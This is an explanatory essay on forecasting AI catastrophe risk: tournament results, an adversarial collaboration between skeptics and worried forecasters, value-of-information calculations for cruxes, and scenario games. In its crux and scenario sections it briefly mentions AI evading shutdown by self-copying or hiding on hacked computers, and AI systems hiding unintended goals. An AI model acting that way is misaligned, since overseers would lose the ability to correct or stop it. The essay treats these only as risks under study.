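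Each camp also thought the other was uninformed. Peter McCluskey, who was worried about AI, found the skeptics' objections naive. A skeptic commenting at Astral Codex Ten agreed with much of his criticism, but said that most of the worried participants had only a superficial understanding of machine learning. Both may be right, since few participants specialized in AI.

The practical explanations are compatible with the one Karger and colleagues give in their 2025 article, that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially when no result could soon prove them wrong. People inclined to keep their opinion can do so more easily if replies take a week.

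Another possibility is that participants were divided by their general sense of how fragile civilization is, rather than by the arguments about AI. Those who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for engineered diseases and nuclear war. If a forecaster's estimate rests on such a general sense, a good argument about machine learning will not shift it much. One reader of the institute's announcement took this idea further and proposed giving all the participants a personality test, which nobody seems to have done. The reader expected experts who volunteer for months of argument about global catastrophe to be unusually open to strange ideas, and the most worried among them to be more anxious than average.

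### Why good predictors of others gave lower risks

Within each group, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates. The median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 3% among all the AI experts and 0.24% among the fifth who predicted others best, though that fifth was only five people. Among superforecasters, the top fifth had 16 members and a median of 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters.

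Hadshar and the institute cite evidence that people who do well on intersubjective scores also do well on short-range forecasts. That evidence is some reason to give these lower figures extra weight.

Apart from superforecasters' familiarity with one another, the scoring may also have produced some of the link. People often judge what others think by what they think themselves. Suppose each participant's guess at the superforecasters' median for extinction falls halfway between their own estimate and the true median of 0.38%. Someone who believes 10% will guess about 5.2% and miss by 4.8 percentage points. Someone who believes 0.01% will guess about 0.2% and miss by less than 0.2 points. Both have the same insight into other people, but the median is so close to zero that a low guess can't miss by much.

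The same mechanism would make the most worried participants overestimate other people's forecasts, which Karger and colleagues count as evidence of motivated reasoning. Skeptics who made the opposite mistake would underestimate by a fraction of a percentage point, too little for anyone to notice. The organizers could check this by scoring predictions by ratios instead of differences. If the best predictors still gave lower estimates of the probability of extinction, the case for listening to them would be stronger.

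### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The institute published its first comparison of the forecasts with real outcomes in September 2025. Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on tests of ability. AI systems did better than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
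| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave two to four times as much probability to each result. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, so if the results were independent, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favor the experts' view of AI progress by that much. They aren't independent, because a single trend towards faster progress could produce all of them, so a fair figure is much lower, perhaps not far above the ratio for one result. Even that would be much stronger evidence than humanity's survival until 2100, which would favor the superforecasters'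 0.38% estimate of extinction risk over the experts' 3% by only 1.03 to 1.

The experts were still surprised, only less so. They had given the olympiad gold medal less than one chance in ten.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

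In both fields, the experts expected more from new technology than the superforecasters did, and they were closer to the truth only where progress turned out to be fast. This weakens the case that their success with AI came from special insight. People may go into a field because they expect a lot from it, and in AI that expectation happened to be more accurate.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about third from the bottom in a group of 100.

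Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it was not more accurate than extending the trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

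When "nothing will change" does so well as a forecast on a set of questions, people score well mainly by not expecting surprises. That habit is useful in most years. But someone who always predicted no change would also be right about AI extinction every year until it happened, so success on these questions can't show who would recognize a real break with the past.

### Does accuracy by 2025 show whom to trust about 2100?

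The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk. It looked for one because, if short-range skill carried over to long-range questions, the opinions of the most accurate participants would be the best available guide to the danger. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

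Given this result, neither the skeptics nor the participants most worried about AI can say that the other group had shown itself to be poor at forecasting. The result fits the explanation that Karger and colleagues gave in 2025, since people who reason carelessly only when nobody can check them would still do well on questions that resolve within three years. It fits equally well if the worried participants are good forecasters who are also right about AI.

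The test was fairly weak. It included at most 169 people, so the correlation has a margin of error of at least 0.15 in either direction. A score based on 38 questions is also a rough measure of skill, which makes any real connection look weaker than it is.

Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that their median short-range forecasts hardly differed. People who give the same answers get the same score, so there is little reason to expect short-range accuracy to show which group is right about 2100. In 2024, before the results were in, he told Rodriguez and Harris that he expected a "muddy picture" and that it was "completely wishful thinking" to suppose two years would show who was right.

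The experts forecast AI benchmarks better than the superforecasters did, which supports their view of how fast AI is advancing. Someone who sided with the superforecasters because of an expectation of slow progress should reconsider. But the experts' better record does not show that they are right about extinction. Most of the gap between the two groups' extinction estimates remained when both assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, and someone can forecast test scores well without knowing how governments and companies will respond to AGI.

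A reader of the institute's announcement noted that several of the strongest performers in Scott Alexander's annual forecasting contests, including the forecasting team Samotsvety and the Metaculus site, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that they shared those higher estimates, which may be why they noticed the pattern.

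More tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the result will favor the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought that outcome more likely. Even a yes would again be mostly about the speed of progress. Forecasts of how quickly governments restrict an AI system after a serious accident, or how often companies lose control of one and regain it, would come closer to what the two groups disagree about.

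## Sustained argument between people who disagree

The 2022 tournament may have ended in stalemate because participants had dozens of questions to get through, waited days for replies, and met few specialists in AI. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute removed most of these obstacles by getting 22 people to argue only about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues reported the results in 2024, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

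### Eleven against eleven

The eleven skeptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) had all taken part in the 2022 tournament. The organizers wanted people who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. To recruit the concerned participants, they started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Several of the concerned participants had good public records on short-range forecasts.

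The skeptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on how AI could transform the world, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes together. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls. The rest of the argument took place on a private forum, where the moderators stepped in if it turned hostile. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

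After eight weeks, the skeptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The ratio between the two medians fell from 250 to about 167.

The debate probably caused little of even that small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the reaction of governments and the public to AI, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Of the other three, one cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, which may have come from the discussion. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, and the last gave no reason. The skeptics' estimates seem to have drifted rather than shifted through persuasion. Five raised their estimates and four lowered them (a tenth only corrected a typing error),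 and their mean fell slightly while their median rose.

The project had no control group. If the organizers had also asked similar people to follow the news for eight weeks without arguing, they could have estimated how much of the drop in the concerned group's estimates would have happened anyway.

Adversarial collaborations in science seem to change more minds. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked researchers who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated, often because each side's theory had held in some conditions. But those scientists could run an experiment together and look at the result, while the participants in the AI project could only agree on what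 to look for by 2030.

### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement, different expectations for the next few years, different expectations for the long run, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

To check for poor engagement, the researchers asked all participants at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants described the skeptics' case much as the skeptics did, saying that many things would have to go wrong before 2100, that killing every human is hard, and that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. The skeptics described the concerned participants' case nearly as well, listing the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to hurry.

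In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group's own list starts with the claim that survival requires many things to go right. One reader noticed that the skeptics' summary leaves this claim out. The skeptics may therefore have missed the reply to their own best argument, that disaster requires many things to go wrong. Nate Soares and Joseph Carlsmith had a similar disagreement over whether to list the steps to disaster or the steps to safety.

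Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement as an explanation for the disagreement "moderate" in their report's summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because people can often summarize an argument without seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group. Still, the participants had far more contact than most people who disagree about AI, and it is hard to believe that simple ignorance of the other side's case kept the two medians more than a hundredfold apart.

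### What a crux is worth

If the two groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, events by 2030 should bring their estimates closer together. The organizers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of these and about an hour each on four. They estimated how likely the event in each question was and what their probability of existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organizers then calculated the probability of catastrophe that participants' answers implied if the event didn't happen.

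The *value of information* of a question is the amount a forecaster expects to learn from its answer. Write U for the catastrophe, C for the crux, and p for the forecaster's present probability of U. If the answer moves the forecaster from p to q, the gain is

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

This is the improvement in the logarithmic score that the forecaster would expect from reporting q instead of p, if q is right. The value of information averages the gain over both answers:

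P(C) × D(P(U if C), p) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), p).

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts catastrophe at 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. It would be very good news, and would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, she goes up to 29.7%. As in a conditional tree, the two figures have to average back to the 25% she started with, and they do:

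0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%.

If they averaged 22%, she would already expect to end up less worried, and should lower her estimate today.

With logarithms to base 10, her gain is 0.0536 if the crux happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will occur would be worth 0.244. Learning whether the crux happens is therefore worth about 5% as much, even though learning that it will happen would cut her estimate by three quarters. There is an 80% chance that it won't happen, and learning that would raise her estimate by less than five percentage points.

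This was typical of the best questions in the study. The most informative question was worth 5.3% of a crystal ball for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median skeptic. Many questions were worth nothing. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a skeptic with the alias Eve, who put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 3%. For a question about deadly and expensive cyberattacks, she gave the attacks a 15% chance of happening, but her estimate of catastrophe would stay at 3% whether or not they did.

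The table gives each group's median answers to some of the questions. Before considering any of these questions, the typical concerned participant put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25%, and the typical skeptic put it at 0.10%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: skeptics | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
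| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.10% |

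Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. The most informative question for the skeptics was about superforecasters, and for the concerned group it was about alignment researchers. Most of the skeptics wouldn't change their estimates at all if alignment researchers changed their minds. Participants probably reasoned that if people whose judgment they trust had changed their minds by 2030, something must have happened that would persuade them too, rather than planning simply to follow the crowd. These questions are therefore poor guides to the disagreement, because they don't identify what would have to happen.

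The participants even disagreed about what some events would mean for the risk. Another question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The concerned group gave this a 43% chance and the skeptics 2%. If it happened, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried about catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

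### Why the best crux closes only about 5% of the gap

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together. The *value of discrimination* measures how much their disagreement is likely to shrink once they both know the answer. It is negative if the disagreement is likely to grow. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated it for all 121 pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant.

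The best question by this measure was the first in the table, about evaluators finding dangerous abilities. It named METR, but a finding by a similar group would also count. The pair with the median result had the aliases Yael and Blake.

| | Chance that evaluators find the abilities | Catastrophe now | Catastrophe if they do | Catastrophe if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
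| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

To weight the two outcomes, Rosenberg and colleagues pooled Yael's 31.5% and Blake's 15% with the geometric mean of odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7,

about one point less than the present 22.7. The study's logarithmic measure gives a reduction of 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues translate into 1.2 points.

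The reduction is small partly because Yael, if she is consistent, can't expect any. Her possible future estimates must average to her present one, so by her own 31.5%, the gap will average 22.7 points, the same as now. By Blake's 15%, it will average about 20.9. The expected reduction comes entirely from Blake thinking a reassuring answer is more likely than Yael does. A crux can close a large part of a gap only if two people disagree strongly about whether it will happen and the answer matters a lot to at least one of them.

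A few pairs met both conditions. Riley, a concerned participant, gave the dangerous abilities a 55% chance, while Flint, a skeptic, gave them 1%. If evaluators didn't find them, Riley would lower the estimated probability of catastrophe from 30% to about 24%. The same question would close 23% of the gap between the two by the study's measure.

The skeptics' low estimates also limit how far they can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. And when a skeptic does move, the gap in percentage points hardly changes. If evaluators found all three abilities, the median skeptic would go from 0.10% to 1%, while the median concerned participant would stay at 25%. The gap would shrink from 24.9 points to 24, but the ratio would fall from 250 to 25. Measured by ratio, this is a much better crux than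 the 5% suggests, at least if the event happens.

Some news would increase the disagreement between the groups. Both groups think the five alignment researchers probably won't halve their estimates. If they don't, the concerned participants will become more worried, while most of the skeptics' views won't change. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that resolving this question would widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%.

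The researchers conclude that different expectations for the period before 2030 explain little of the dispute. That is fair for single questions, but Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the project couldn't test combinations of answers. Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible sets of answers, and nobody can make a forecast for each. Several surprises in the same direction might change people's estimates much more than any one of them would.

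### The next thousand years

The two groups largely agreed about how capable AI will become. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed far more about when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never".

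The skeptics attributed those extra centuries to several possible obstacles. People might have to do the last few percent of tasks for a long time, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots might lag behind software, which would make it harder for AI to take control of physical resources. People might also decide not to use the AI they had built. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being in wide use, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

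At a participant's suggestion, the organizers then asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included AI causing human extinction (through misuse, by accident or on purpose), halving the human population, or lowering average human well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When a bad outcome from AI first occurs | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
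| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The skeptics' first three figures add up to nearly 40%, not 30%, because medians don't have to add up.)

Eight weeks of argument had reduced the ratio between the two groups' estimates from 250 to 167, whereas changing the question reduced it to 1.3. When two estimates of AI risk differ, this evidence suggests checking whether they use the same definition and deadline before asking who has heard which arguments.

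Rodriguez took the result to mean that the skeptics mainly expect things to go wrong later. Timing is clearly part of the explanation, since the concerned group places nearly all of its probability before 2100 and the skeptics place most of theirs afterwards. But the question also included less extreme outcomes, which had a larger effect. Including them while keeping the 2100 deadline reduces the ratio from 167 to 4.6, and extending the deadline then reduces it to 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the narrowing comes from the broader outcome, though the shares might differ if the deadline could be extended first.

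The similar totals may also reflect different fears. For the period before 2100, the skeptics' medians for the three kinds of AI extinction add up to 0.06%, out of their total of 7.6%. The concerned group's add up to 15.5%, nearly half of their 35%. The skeptics put the chance that misuse of AI would make people miserable by 2100 at 4%, compared with the concerned group's 2%. The skeptics' 30% over a thousand years could therefore consist mostly of futures in which humans survive but are unhappy, so it doesn't show that they also expect extinction, but later.

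The two groups are much closer on the total than before, but they agree less than they appear to. The median skeptic gave a 70% chance of avoiding all these outcomes for a thousand years, and at least three quarters of the concerned group gave a lower chance.

### What counts as an extraordinary claim

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that humans, who have lasted hundreds of thousands of years, will be extinct within 77 years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans will go on thriving alongside machines much smarter than they are.

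Rosenberg and colleagues found this kind of difference throughout the discussions. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps because they thought the world is complicated and such arguments about the future usually fail. They wanted evidence of an AI actually doing something dangerous. The concerned group was more willing to rely on theory because it considered past cases a poor guide to something so new.

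Two readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether this is a difference in worldview. One pointed out that the difference would be one of worldview only if the concerned participants also trusted long arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for a belief they are attached to. The other suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves. On this view, anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain why, which takes several steps, while people who expect the future to resemble the past can simply point to the past.

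The organizers can't distinguish between these possibilities because they asked only about AI. Karger acknowledged to Rodriguez and Harris that worldviews are hard to capture with data, and the evidence is mostly the organizers' reading of the forum and the calls. Karger would like to ask people how close the world came to nuclear disaster during the Cold War. If their answers predicted their estimates for AI, that would be some evidence for a general belief about how fragile the world is.

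Another approach is to sort the premises of the arguments by type. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, does this for debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, classifying premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. The cruxes in the 2023 project mostly concerned facts that someone could check by 2030. Two people could agree on all those facts and still disagree widely about AI risk because they hold different views about what causes what, or about which futures are bad.

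### How much 22 people can show

Commenters on the institute's summary disagreed about what to infer from the skeptics remaining unconvinced. One argued that if careful people with no obvious reason for bias spend 80 hours on the case for AI risk and still don't accept it, the case is probably weaker than its supporters think. A member of the concerned group replied that the organizers had chosen these superforecasters because they disagreed, so their disagreement at the end was not very surprising. One of the two domain experts on the skeptical side answered that the result was still informative, because the skeptics could have started low and gone up by a few points as they found holes in their earlier thinking, but didn't.

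The selection problem is serious because the organizers invited only people whose forecasts in the 2022 tournament were below 1%, and four months of such arguments there had already failed to persuade them. The first commenter countered that the superforecasters in 2022 were a fairly ordinary sample and hadn't changed their forecasts either. That partly answers the objection, but it doesn't show how 80 hours on AI alone would affect a superforecaster who began at 3%.

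The concerned group has a similar problem. Open Philanthropy had long taken AI risk seriously, and its staff recommended people who could present the worried view clearly. Such people have usually heard the common objections and have answers ready. They may also have learned the arguments from one another. If so, their eleven estimates provide less evidence than eleven independent ones would.

The skeptics did more than twice as many hours of work as the concerned group, read material that people sympathetic to that group had recommended, and could question specialists in AI risk. The project is therefore a better test of whether arguments for concern persuade skeptics than of the reverse.

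With eleven people on each side, the ranking of the cruxes is also uncertain, and Rosenberg and colleagues warn that chance could account for the order of many of the questions. The answers also depended on how long people thought. One question asked about two AI disasters in a row, the second much larger than the first. After about ten minutes, the median concerned participant said that this would raise the chance of existential catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour with nearly the same question, the median answer was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

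### Cruxes since 2023

Most of the questions run until 2030. One asked whether, by then, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or any of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. The skeptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%.

Neither group expected to change its estimate of the danger much if AI solved one of the problems. The median skeptic would go from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant would go down from 25% to 20%. By the study's measure, the answer was only about 0.3% as useful to the median concerned participant as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. Most of the questions about AI's abilities mattered similarly little. For example, whether AI could reliably write 10,000 lines of code without a bug made no difference to the median skeptic. So the rapid progress since 2023 is mostly not the kind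 of evidence that these 22 people said would change their minds.

Answering the question about dangerous abilities would do the most to bring the groups together, but the question stays open until the end of 2030 unless an evaluator reports all three abilities sooner. The two sides may then disagree about what counts as having an ability. For example, an AI could "evade being deactivated" because other copies restart whenever someone stops one, or because it has broken into well-defended computers and hidden there. The second is much harder and would worry most people far more.

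Participants may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. The concerned group said new AI policies would have little effect on their estimates, yet three of them lowered theirs during the project because policymakers had started paying attention. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he hadn't seen good data on whether people can forecast how new information will change their estimates. If they can't, resolving some of these cruxes may change the two groups' estimates much more than either group expects.

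## Scenario workshops, Delphi panels and public events

People who can't foresee how an event would change their minds can act it out in a scenario workshop and see the consequences of their decisions.

### Two games and a set of stories

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 people. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn covers two years. Each team chooses two policy actions, anything from a treaty to a cyberattack, and decides what AI research to fund. It can keep either choice secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, partly by rolling dice.

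Near the end of a game, one or more teams often build AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll typically decides whether the outcome is good, even if the players have spent several turns on safety research and treaties. In almost all games, the facilitator asked the team about to release such a system whether it wanted to wait. No team delayed because of safety concerns, although many players worked on AI risk or were training to. This is weak evidence about real companies, because the players had only a few hours and risked nothing by losing.

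The nonprofit AI Futures Project runs a similar exercise based on "AI 2027", its story of how companies might build superhuman AI by the end of 2027. According to its *About Us* page, it has run more than 30 versions, each lasting four hours with 8 to 14 players. The game opens in April 2027, just after an American company has built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with superintelligence, which sometimes does what people intended and sometimes doesn't. Every game includes cyberattacks, and a few have escalated to a world war.

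Changing one assumption can reverse a scenario's outcome. In one version, an unusually competent and worried US government negotiated a pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China had that role instead, and the AIs won easily.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a set of five stories for officials to test their policies against. For the first edition, written in 2023, the office worked with more than 70 experts. They picked five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI will become and how far countries will cooperate, and described two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The office removed those that made no sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition keeps the method but separates out job loss as a sixth uncertainty and rewrites all the stories.

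The new stories range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at almost all mental work from 2029. In "Take-Off", the US and China neglect safety as they race each other, and the AI systems hide goals that their developers never meant to give them.

### Why the organizers give no probabilities

None of these three exercises produced a probability of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project makes numerical forecasts, for instance of when AI will reach certain abilities, but it does so separately from the game. The Government Office for Science says that the likelihood of each scenario is outside the scope of its work.

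The office gives a reason much like Narayanan and Kapoor's. It argues that when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, nobody can remove the uncertainty by collecting data or calculating probabilities. The design of the stories creates two more obstacles. The stories aren't mutually exclusive, since the real future could mix several or pass from one to another, so their probabilities needn't add up to 100%. They also leave out anything the UK government might do in response.

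These are good reasons not to print a percentage beside each story. But an official with a limited budget still has to decide whether to prepare mainly for "Slow Burn" or for "Take-Off", and that requires some view of which is more likely. The office itself makes forecasts in words, for example that AI systems will "likely" work more autonomously by 2030. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, from the think tank RAND and Metaculus, therefore proposes combining scenarios with forecasts from a large group. The questions would be based on the scenarios, and the forecasters would estimate the probabilities.

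The share of bad endings among the British stories is an editorial decision, so readers can't work out a probability by counting stories. The experts in 2023 chose stories for their variety, so the fact that one of the five has AI systems secretly working against people doesn't make the chance of that one in five. In 2026 the office added a more cheerful story, "Augmented Growth", to give a more balanced picture.

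Counting how games end is no better. Suppose two teams in Intelligence Rising release advanced AI on the last turn and each has a 70% chance of rolling "safe". Since one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending, the chance of a good one is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The organizers could estimate this figure very precisely by running a thousand games, but it follows from the odds they set in the rules.

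### Imagining an event and expecting it

Even an exercise without numbers can change the estimates people give afterwards. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked 97 students to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did (Carroll, 1978, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*).

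In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, though not a better win-loss record. Some students in both experiments also had to explain how the imagined event came about, but this made no further difference. Carroll concluded that people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind easily, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Other researchers later found the same effect when they asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested.

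Elections and football seasons are familiar events with fairly even odds, so these results don't show how much imagining a machine takeover would raise someone's estimate. The dramatic scenario in Field's experiment hardly changed readers' opinions, but they read for only five minutes, while a workshop lasts much longer and gives each participant a role.

Steven Adler played the AI in a session of the AI 2027 exercise. He rolled dice at the start to determine the AI's values, and got an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. With a different roll, he might have spent the session trying to help people. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler says the role showed him what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI.

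The dice roll gives no information about real AI systems, so it shouldn't affect anyone's estimate of the real danger. The organizers could test whether it does with little extra work. They could ask every player for a probability of catastrophe before and after the game, then compare the games in which the dice produced a friendly AI with those in which they didn't. Any difference would come from what the players happened to imagine.

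The people who run the games may be affected too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that their worries about an AI race and a war over it grew significantly as they ran Intelligence Rising. They designed the game and acknowledge that they steer its stories in particular directions, so some of what they learned may reflect their own assumptions.

### Too many plausible futures

Philip Tetlock, who later helped organize the 2022 tournament, tested scenario exercises on professional political experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment*. Consultants had long sold these exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Clients were supposed to imagine a wider range of futures than usual and work out what might lead to each, as the economist Bryan Caplan explains at Econlib (2006).

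Tetlock's experts did this for sets of possible futures of which exactly one had to happen, so the probabilities should have added up to one. After the experts had developed a story for each future, their probabilities added up to more than one. Open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters, were especially prone to this because they could see how almost any story might come true.

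In an invented example, an expert gives three possible futures for a country probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. She then works through a detailed story for each, finds all three more convincing than before, and raises each probability by ten points. The new figures, 60%, 40% and 30%, add up to 130%.

This is a mistake whatever happens to the country. Under the Brier score, added up over the three futures, her penalty if the first one comes true is

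(0.6 − 1)² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.41,

while her original figures would have cost her

(0.5 − 1)² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

The gap is also 0.03 if the second or third future comes true. She would have done better not to raise her figures, and she can see this by adding them up.

People who estimate AI risk rarely see their probabilities add up to more than 100%, which would warn them that some are too high. Workshops on AI catastrophe usually focus on how things could go wrong, and the organizers then ask at most for the probability of a catastrophe. If the stories raise a participant's answer from 5% to 15%, the implied chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 95% to 85%, so the total is still 100% and doesn't reveal the inflation. Organizers could reveal it by having participants write equally detailed stories about good and uneventful futures, and estimate the probability of every story.

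### What scenarios are good for

People who use scenarios reply that the first estimate may have been too low because the forecaster overlooked something. Herman Kahn, who wrote scenarios about nuclear war, said they provide "ersatz experience". Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) explains that this is meant for situations without clear precedent, such as the arrival of nuclear weapons. In the experiments behind support theory, spelling out the causes of natural death raised people's estimates and brought them closer to the truth.

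In 2019 the makers of Intelligence Rising made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would have to consider that possibility. The faster timeline proved more accurate than their own forecasts.

Practicing for a disaster doesn't guarantee that anyone will be ready for it. Axios points out that many countries responded badly to COVID-19 despite countless earlier reports and war games about a pandemic.

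Scenarios therefore seem better suited to finding possibilities than to judging how likely they are. When Tetlock's later forecasting project taught volunteers to use scenarios, it encouraged them to imagine new futures but warned them against giving probabilities that add up to more than one and expecting too much change. LEAP separates these two tasks in another way, by writing the scenarios itself and asking its panel for the probability of catastrophe in each.

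### How a Delphi panel works

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get a group judgment from experts without putting them in a room together. The experts answer in rounds, and between rounds they see an anonymous summary that typically gives the median, the range of the middle half of the answers, and the main arguments. The organizers stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the answers stop changing, and report the last round's median.

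In an open discussion, the first or most senior person to speak can set the direction, and anyone who has defended a figure in public may be embarrassed to abandon it. The members of a Delphi panel don't know who gave which figure, and nobody sees them change their minds. But they can't question one another, so a misunderstanding that a short conversation would clear up may last through every round.

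Open discussion can also make a group more extreme. Since the 1960s, psychologists have found that people who lean the same way tend to lean further that way after talking something over, an effect they call group polarization. This happens partly because people want to be at least as committed as the others in the group, and partly because they hear new arguments, most of them for the side they already favored.

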